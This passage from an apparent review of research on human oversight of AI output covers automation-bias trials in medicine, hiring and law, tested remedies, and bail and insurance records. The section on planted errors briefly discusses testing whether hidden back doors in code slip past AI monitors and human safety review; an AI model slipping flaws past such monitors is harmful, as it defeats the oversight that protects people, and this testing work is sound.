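Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reason, replied that wrong information from any source has this effect, and that the trial therefore shows nothing specific to AI. The trial cannot rule this out, because everyone in it could see AI advice. A better trial would add a group with no advice and a group that received the same errors attributed to a colleague. If the errors did more damage when attributed to ChatGPT, that would be good evidence of automation bias, while equal damage would mean that doctors are vulnerable to plausible mistakes in general.

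Warning reviewers about AI makes sense for a firm if they trust machines too much. But if any plausible draft misleads them, the warnings will achieve little, and a junior analyst's draft needs the same checks as an AI agent's.

Other experiments include a comparison group that received no advice. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients from written cases. Advice from a systematically biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with no AI. Showing them which parts of an X-ray the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce this effect. So bad advice can be worse than none, although the trial did not test the same advice from a human.

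Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how much more often doctors make an AI assistant's mistakes when they see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, about half of them with live suggestions from the assistant. In the other consultations the assistant ran unseen in the background, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes on their own. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 38.8% of the time without seeing its suggestion and 55.8% of the time when they saw it.

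That 17-point gap could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the assistant's maker. But if the estimates are right, about 70% of the apparent deference would have happened anyway. That estimate roughly quantifies Laux and Ruschemeier's point that a mistaken approval does not by itself prove automation bias. The assistant knew only what came up in conversation, so a doctor who asked the wrong questions could mislead the assistant as well as themselves.

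Despite the bad suggestions, the assistant helped overall. The doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the share of lists that included the right one rose from 62.3% without the assistant to 74.6% with it. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, since the doctors without it could not look anything up.

### Whether expertise protects the reviewer

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation bias in mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. Wrong suggestions thus had a much smaller effect on experienced radiologists, but the effect was still large. Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues,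 the experiment did not measure how participants performed without suggestions. The most experienced group was also very small.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 doctors an unusually good chance to notice that an AI was unreliable. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease, chose whether to give each one a new drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because under either one, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

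The doctors generally followed the labels and struggled to learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors also failed to notice that.

Part of the reason is that acting on a label produces evidence for it. Suppose a doctor treats 25 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 15 of the other 30. About 18 patients in the first group and 13 in the second will recover, which seems to confirm the labels. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recover in each group. A health authority could make the same mistake. If it accepts an AI's forecast that a clinic is in decline and leaves the vacant doctor's post unfilled, attendance will probably fall as predicted.

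The results also give Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu some support. In an earlier version with ordinary internet users, Vinas and colleagues did not present the labels as an AI's work, and the labels misled people in much the same way. The doctors' general attitudes to AI made no detectable difference to how often they gave the drug.

The experiment is weaker evidence about medical expertise than its use of doctors might suggest, because the disease was invented and there were no patient histories, so the doctors couldn't use their training to check the labels. It tested whether professionals learn from feedback, and they learned poorly even when the feedback was immediate and accurate, which it rarely is for consultants.

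### Biased recommendations in hiring

Hiring is closer to an ethical judgement, because a reviewer is supposed to catch unfairness as well as error. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they rejected no applicants without human review.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether such review removes racial bias. They gave 528 people in the United States job descriptions and five CVs at a time, with four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified and had CVs of similar quality; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check, so the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. In every remaining trial, the participant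 had therefore chosen two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Without AI, or with even-handed recommendations, participants favoured White and non-White candidates about equally often. For well-paid jobs, they favoured White candidates 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only White candidates, and non-White candidates 91% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real systems, it favoured White candidates for these jobs about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

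Scepticism only partly protected participants, since those who considered the recommendations poor still changed their choices under some conditions. Previous experience of hiring made no detectable difference. Some participants first took a test of unconscious racial associations, of the kind companies often use in bias training. They seemed to choose candidates who defied stereotypes about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically reliable.

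The discrimination in this experiment appears only across many decisions. When four candidates are equally good, no single choice is a mistake, and using the AI's preference to break the tie seems harmless. A conscientious reviewer who checks one shortlist at a time may therefore never see the pattern. This is a strong argument for Baum and Laux's suggestion that someone independent should look for patterns across cases.

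The participants were paid online volunteers, not recruiters, and they had no interviews to conduct or colleagues to answer to. Real recruiters might take more care, but they might also have more CVs to get through. A European study of discrimination did use professionals, but it belongs with the field evidence.

### Lawyers and legal AI

In law, experiments have kept up fairly well with the technology, though most have used students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reported the first randomised trial, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and unevenly.

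Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, repeated the exercise with two systems from 2024. Vincent AI is a legal tool that searches for real sources and bases its answers on them, and OpenAI's o1-preview is an early model that works through a problem before answering. Werner (2025), in *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*, reports 127 students, while Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?* reports 137 for the published version.

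Vincent AI and o1-preview both significantly improved the quality of the students' work, unlike GPT-4. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with statistically significant gains ranging from 50% to 130%. The students did especially well with AI when analysing complaints and drafting persuasive letters. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented content, such as cases that do not exist, while those using Vincent AI produced about as much invented content as students with no AI.

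This result is useful for choosing a tool, because fabrication is easier to catch when the reader can open the source. Access to sources does not help with the omissions that Relins and Birks warn about, since a memo can cite only real cases and still leave out the decisive one.

The trial did not measure what either system would have scored alone. Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025) reports a separate comparison that tested AI tools and lawyers on legal research questions, but not the two working together. The AI tools scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers averaged 69%, although the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. Together, the two studies do not show whether a lawyer improves the work of a good legal AI, which a client paying for the lawyer's review would want to know.

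A trial from April 2026 offers some evidence against the fear that AI erodes professional skill. About 100 law students wrote a memo summarising the law from a set of materials, then applied the law to a client's problem and revised their work. Those who used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the summary did it faster and 50% to 70% better, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that they also did better in later work after losing access to the AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, told Law360 that the AI had helped the students understand the legal framework (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

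The finding seems to conflict with Bainbridge's argument about lost skills, but her argument concerns years without practice, and the trial followed students through only one sequence of tasks. Midwest Frontier AI also points out that the other group used AI as a final editor, so the trial compared early use with late use. That may be the more useful comparison for the consultant in the clinic case. If she asks an agent to explain the clinics' finances before she forms a view, she could be better able to judge its draft, provided that the explanation is right.

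### What carries over to consulting-type work

Most of these experiments gave people a short, fixed file and scored them against a known answer. Consulting-type work has neither. When researchers planted errors, they also planted many of them. For example, half the recommendations in the flawed set that Qazi and colleagues used were wrong.

Wrong AI recommendations probably sway people in real consulting work too. They swayed doctors, radiologists and the consultants at BCG, with several kinds of AI, and the effect doesn't seem to depend on the task having a known answer. It could well be stronger in consulting, because a doctor can at least compare a suggested diagnosis with the patient's symptoms, while there is no equivalent single test for a recommendation to close the smallest clinic.

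The tie-breaking effect from the hiring experiment should also hold here, and it may be the most relevant finding for advice that depends on values. If the three clinics come out nearly equal, the order in which the agent ranks them could decide which one closes without anyone making an obvious mistake. This effect would be harder for a consultant to detect than for a recruiter. A firm can add up its shortlists and find that it keeps favouring one group, but the health authority will probably close only one clinic. The consultancy would have to look for a pattern across different clients' projects, such as repeatedly recommending whatever is cheapest per visit.

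The size of these effects will not carry over to an agent that errs in one finding out of fifty, because the 12-point loss occurred when half the advice was wrong. Reviewers would have fewer errors to follow, but research on rare targets suggests that they would catch a smaller share of them.

The average lack of synergy may not carry over either. Most of the experiments gave the person and the AI much the same information, and Vinas and colleagues removed patient histories on purpose. That is a sound way to isolate one cause but, like the benchmarks, it leaves out contextual knowledge. The meta-analyses are therefore not evidence for or against a consultant who has visited the clinic and learned about the empty doctor's post. She may still fail to act on that fact when a fluent draft supports a different conclusion.

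Contact with the client is the hardest difference to allow for. A board member who knows that the bus stops running in spring could read the draft and catch an error that the consultant and the agent both missed. But the board may also badly want the cheaper answer and press the consultant to accept a draft that provides it. None of these experiments gave the reviewer a client with its own knowledge and wishes, so they don't show which effect is stronger.

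## Trials of ways to make human review work better

To help reviewers tell which AI answers to accept, researchers have proposed changing when reviewers see the AI's answer, what they see beside it, and which cases they review. They have tested some of these changes in randomised trials, but others are still only recommendations.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing requires reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. This means they have to examine the evidence themselves, and can compare their own judgement with the AI's.

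*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested human review of an AI that got steadily worse. The 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after learning that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the AI's recommendations so that they were correct on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before classifying each sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer.

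Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, people who judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the answer first. Half the recordings were normal, so guessing would score about 50%. The gap between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but scores varied so widely that chance alone would produce a last-block difference this large nearly one time in ten. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. The trial therefore provides no evidence that cognitive forcing helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

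People's initial answers, given before they saw the AI's answers, did not get significantly worse as the AI failed. So in the last block, those who judged first must have changed right answers to wrong ones more often than they changed wrong answers to right ones. Participants' confidence fell faster than their trust in the system, so Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves sooner than they doubted the AI. Only 12.5% reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when asked directly about changes.

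Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced physicians, although experience made no detectable difference. In the last block, the system was wrong every time and also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, so it is impossible to tell which fault confused people. Real failures are often subtler and could be harder to notice.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together beat the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants missed the first standard, scoring 81% against the AI's 90%. In the other three blocks, they met the first standard by beating the failing AI, but missed the second because they did worse than unaided people. A hospital could report that its doctors had improved on the AI when they would have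 done better without it. The right comparison depends on what the hospital would otherwise do, and the hospital should choose that comparison before seeing the results.

Other evidence also supports having reviewers form their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

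But deferring to an AI that is usually right can improve the result. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both. Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they judged first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored 87% and unaided doctors 75%, so deferring to it usually helped. Deference doesn't explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, though, where the AI was always wrong and people who saw its answer first still seemed to do better.

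Some researchers use "cognitive forcing" more broadly, for questions that interrupt a reviewer who has already seen the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of them with a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered what might fail, but not significantly fewer than those who answered no questions.

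A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, seems to show that looking for assumptions made people less accurate. But it ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results and also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Either way, the experiment does not show that either question works better than asking reviewers no question.

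Earlier results are mixed too. Ghosh and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people found the most effective versions frustrating. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, cites other work in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias.

### Warnings about particular answers

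A general warning about AI can make a reviewer more suspicious, but it doesn't identify which answers to doubt. In signal detection terms, it shifts her threshold without improving her sensitivity. A warning about a particular answer could improve both her threshold and her sensitivity.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested such warnings on 72 doctors. The trial required participants to have at least ten hours of training in language models, according to its FindATrial entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*. Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests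 and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three AI models from different families.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. In the earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, flawed recommendations lowered scores by about 12 points, so the warnings may recover much of that loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

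The researchers call the traffic light a behavioural nudge, but it also gave doctors new information by showing which recommendations other AI models rated as doubtful. The trial can't show whether doctors thought harder about those cases or simply followed the lights. If they followed the lights, they were deferring to three AI models instead of one, and their decisions would be no safer when all the models made the same mistake. A trial in which some of the lights were deliberately wrong could distinguish between the two explanations.

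### Explanations

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of 45 studies, found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in an AI's wrong recommendations, even though they should let the reviewer check the AI's reasoning as well as its answer.

According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, Xu and colleagues compared four displays: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, heat maps and plain-language explanations. Among lay people, plain-language explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right, by about 13%, and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by about 21%. If both figures are percentage points, these explanations improve lay people's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

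Physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but medical students deferred more. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as evidence. A consultant could be an expert on how clinics run but know little more than a lay person about the building surveys in the same report.

Explanations in the reviewer's own professional terms have shown a small benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. Thirty-four improved, but 20 got worse.

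*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a display that shows an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues offer a possible reason from their study of a coding agent, in which people often ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect, or found evidence of it and misread it. A reviewer may have less need for another account of how the agent did the work than for a specific test that would give a different result if the work were wrong.

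### Sending people only some of the cases

Selective review sends a person only the outputs that seem likely to be wrong. When the AI rarely errs, this can make a reviewer useful again, because errors are more common among the cases she sees.

The reviewer in the error model catches 60% of errors and spoils 5% of correct outputs. If an AI makes errors in 2% of its outputs, 1,000 outputs will contain 20 errors. A filter might pick out 100 of those outputs, containing 15 of the errors.

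| What she reviews | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong results left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All 1,000 outputs | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| The 100 selected | 9 | 4.3 | 15.3 |
| The 100 selected, if she catches only 30% of errors | 4.5 | 4.3 | 19.8 |

Errors that remain after filtering can be harder for reviewers to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined people checking matches proposed by face recognition software. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but at the strictest setting reviewers caught less than half the share of them that they caught at lower settings. The faces that the software still matched wrongly were presumably also harder for people to tell apart.

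Selective review also depends on how well the system signals its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A firm that compared only accuracy would have missed this difference in workload.

Reviewers may prefer to focus on borderline cases. In Faas and colleagues' grading workshops, participants disliked checking every answer but thought it worthwhile to look closely at borderline marks. Faas and colleagues drew twelve design recommendations from such comments but have not tested how the recommendations affect accuracy.

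### Planting known errors

A firm can measure its reviewers by planting errors and counting how many they catch. Airports similarly insert images of fictitious weapons into baggage X-rays, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research on how well this measures performance. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends that AI developers plant flaws, such as a hidden back door in code, and report the share that gets past both AI monitors and people. It reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so testing only the human reviewers would miss most of the ways a flaw could get through.

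Researchers routinely use planted errors to measure reviewers, as in the trials above. Trials in offices still need to test whether planted errors also make professionals more vigilant, and whether the earlier proposal to pay reviewers for finding them works. Planting could work by making errors less rare, but the research on rare targets suggests that it would mostly lower the reviewer's threshold for calling something an error, so she might also spoil more correct work.

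A firm has to plant many errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the AI's own. Someone also has to remove every planted error she misses before the work goes out.

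### A second AI as critic

Asking a second AI to criticise the first avoids the problem the BCG consultants had when they challenged the AI's answer and it defended the same answer more forcefully. The second AI helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would accumulate as a firm added AI reviewers and could take a human reviewer a long time to dismiss.

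In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing 2,960 points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were competitive with the best human ones and raised valid criticisms that people had missed. But the AI reviewers' points overlapped with one another far more than the human reviewers' did. A firm that can add only one more check to an AI draft might therefore get more new criticisms from a person than from another AI.

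An AI critique may also make human reviewers' ratings more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who read the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas its original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish an effect, and they could have agreed more closely either because the critique informed them or because it narrowed what they looked at.

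A model that critiques another model's work also needs the evidence behind that work. In a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, a second model looked for problems in AI-written reviews, and people inspected only the reviews it flagged. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the organisers did not give this second model the papers under review. It could therefore flag a badly argued review but could not check a review's claims against the paper.

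Most of this work measures the AI critics without measuring how well people do when they use them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues comes closest to testing both together. Its traffic-light signals came from other AI models, and the doctors who saw them did better.

### When the AI checks the professional

In the reverse arrangement, the professional does the work and the AI looks for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built a tool of this kind, called AI Consult, using GPT-4o. It reads clinicians' notes during a visit and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice they can choose to open and red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can leave their decision unchanged.

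*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Independent physicians rated a sample of the notes without knowing who had used it. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

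At first, clinicians often ignored the alerts. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, which was similar to the share in the comparison group, where the tool ran but clinicians couldn't see its alerts. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues and showed clinicians how they ranked at resolving alerts. The share fell to 20%, while the comparison group's stayed at 40%. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its alerts, so the coaching may not explain the whole drop. Clinicians also seemed to learn from the tool: the share of their visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

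A ranking like Penda's rewards people for clearing the AI's alerts, which is reasonable only while those alerts are good. The physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was green. They also judged care from written notes, and the tool may have improved the notes more than the care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

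*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later trial in the same network, measured patient outcomes. Among 9,347 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. Expert reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with the tool.

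The trial makes a large short-term benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. Failures were so rare that detecting a benefit would take about 139,000 people, a co-author told Michigan Public (2026). The trial also began four days after the first study ended, so unless the researchers kept the same groups, some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool.

Its most useful result for other professions comes from an expert review of 1,000 red alerts. The experts considered the AI's advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts judged the clinicians' response unjustified in 72%. This time nobody offered incentives to use the tool. Having the professional go first may make them less likely to follow bad advice, but they can still neglect good advice.

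A professional's conclusion can also influence the AI that checks it. In a sample of cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor entered them first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A firm might get a more independent check by giving the AI the evidence without the professional's conclusion.

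### Which remedies suit the clinic report

The consultant's firm could still use most of these remedies, even though there is no known correct answer to check the clinic recommendation against. It could apply them to parts of the report that someone can check, or to the way she reaches her view. None of the trials tested the remedies on this kind of advice.

Of these methods, having reviewers form their own judgment before seeing the AI's draft is the easiest to apply to consulting. Before opening the draft, the consultant could write down what she learned on her visits, which options she expects to see and who stands to lose. She would then have a note of the unfilled doctor's post, which she might otherwise forget when reading a fluent argument about falling demand. The heart-sound trial suggests that she may not stick to what she wrote, so the firm could also require her to record how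 the final report deals with each item.

A reliability rating would suit the attendance figures or the bus timetable but not the recommendation. If three AI models all recommended closing the smallest clinic, their agreement might only reflect a shared assumption that cost per visit matters most. It would be more useful to have a second AI make the best case for keeping that clinic open, using the same files but without seeing the draft's conclusion. The board could weigh that case without anyone having to declare it correct.

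For selective review, the firm could have her check the inputs that affect the result, instead of choosing them by the AI's confidence. The agent would vary each figure and weight in its scoring table, and she would examine those that change which clinic closes. Some would be facts to verify, and others, such as the weight on journey times, would be choices for the board. She would have to look for missing facts and options separately, because varying the table's entries would not reveal them.

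Planted errors can work even here, because whoever plants one knows what they changed. A colleague could alter a travel time, or delete clinic staff from the list of people affected, and see whether she notices. Omissions would be especially worth planting, because Litvak's AI reviewers missed several. The firm would learn little about her from one report, so it would need to combine results from many projects.

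The firm could also reverse the roles, with the consultant writing the recommendation and the AI checking her figures and looking for options she has left out. This would save less time, but she would use her knowledge of the clinics from the start and stay in practice. As in Kenya, the firm would need to find out whether she acts on the AI's comments. It should not rank her by how many she accepts, because she may have good reason to reject a comment that treats the cheapest option as the best.

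## Records from systems in daily use

Records of real decisions show how people review AI output when the work is routine and the consequences are real. But a reviewer's decision often removes the evidence needed to judge it, a problem researchers avoid in experiments by planting errors whose right answers they know. If a judge jails a defendant whom an algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have turned up for trial. Researchers have to infer what would have happened, which is not always possible.

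### Bail judges and the outcomes nobody sees

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, made this inference for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that a defendant misses a court date or commits a new crime before the case ends. An algorithm scores that risk from facts such as age, criminal record and current charges, and recommends release or detention. The judges detained 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. Overall, they overrode it in 18% of cases.

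A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them reoffend, so that number is a poor measure of her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated them using the court's rota, which assigned similar defendants to judges on comparable shifts more or less by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their results approximate what would happen if everyone in that group went free. The researchers plotted the 62 judges' release and misconduct rates, drew a line through them and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for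 different risk scores to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at every judge's release rate.

At the same release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. After allowing for chance, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than if they had released people at random, though the plausible range is from about 40% to nearly all of them. By the main estimate, releasing every defendant would have led to misconduct in 14.7% of cases, compared with 15.9% among those the judges released. That difference may be due to chance, but it is no evidence that the judges were detaining the defendants more likely to commit misconduct.

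These estimates depend on how well the line fits cases nobody observed. Drawing it in other ways gave similar results, as did weighting each type of misconduct by its cost to society. A remaining weakness is that arrests reflect police activity as well as defendants' behaviour.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges did, so a court that monitored only override rates could not have identified them. Experience, sex, race, political party and legal training made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in this group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

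Better and worse judges also treated the facts in the risk score similarly. They differed in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored, many of which were in the same written report. The worse judges were harder than the better ones on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicted much. But they were more lenient when court staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct.

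The worse judges also reacted more to irrelevant news. When an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly moved. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographics such as race.

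This is the closest evidence from real decisions for the earlier argument about contextual knowledge. Most of these judges had relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, but used them badly. A consultant who overrides an agent because of the empty doctor's post resembles the better judges only if the vacancy explains the fall in attendance. Her firm could record the fact behind each override and later check, where possible, which kinds of fact mattered.

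The explanation is less certain than the main result. Estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the researchers put judges in the "better" group unless they could classify them as worse than the algorithm with at least 90% confidence. Some judges in that group probably were worse. The better judges also ordered drug treatment and supervision more often, while the others relied more on cash bail. Treatment and supervision may have prevented some misconduct, so part of the better judges' advantage may have come from these orders rather than from predicting defendants' behaviour. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the advantage, however, because judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second.

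A recommendation can also change how a decision affects the person who makes it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. One plausible reason is that a judge who followed the recommendation is partly protected from blame if the defendant reoffends.

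Public scrutiny does not necessarily make judges use the algorithm better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote and then returned to their usual rate, while misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Unlike the bail judges, who made real choices even if most chose badly, doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, appear to have made very few. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, investigated the company's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system with The Capitol Forum in 2023. The system checked each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered that test or treatment acceptable, and sent claims that didn't match to a company doctor for denial.

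According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, whereas two minutes per claim would have taken 10,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds, and former employees said that the doctors did not see patients' records. The doctors could formally refuse to sign, but they lacked epistemic access, one of the four conditions for effective oversight, and so could not know when they should refuse.

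One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, himself a doctor, had bone pain, and the test confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, although such a record would normally require a test. An independent reviewer then overturned the denial. A single case chosen by journalists cannot show how many other denials were wrong. Appeal outcomes cannot show that either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those who did may have had stronger cases.

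Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for correctly coded claims, and that it does not deny anyone care because the review takes place after treatment. In a statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company added that the process is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". A list of matching codes is much simpler than a language model, but a doctor who signs its results without looking at the patient's file has the same problem as someone who signs an AI's draft without looking at the sources.

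Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its doctors considered the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and would reverse a denial if an appeal established medical need.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors used the system. The judge rejected an interpretation that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits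 because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

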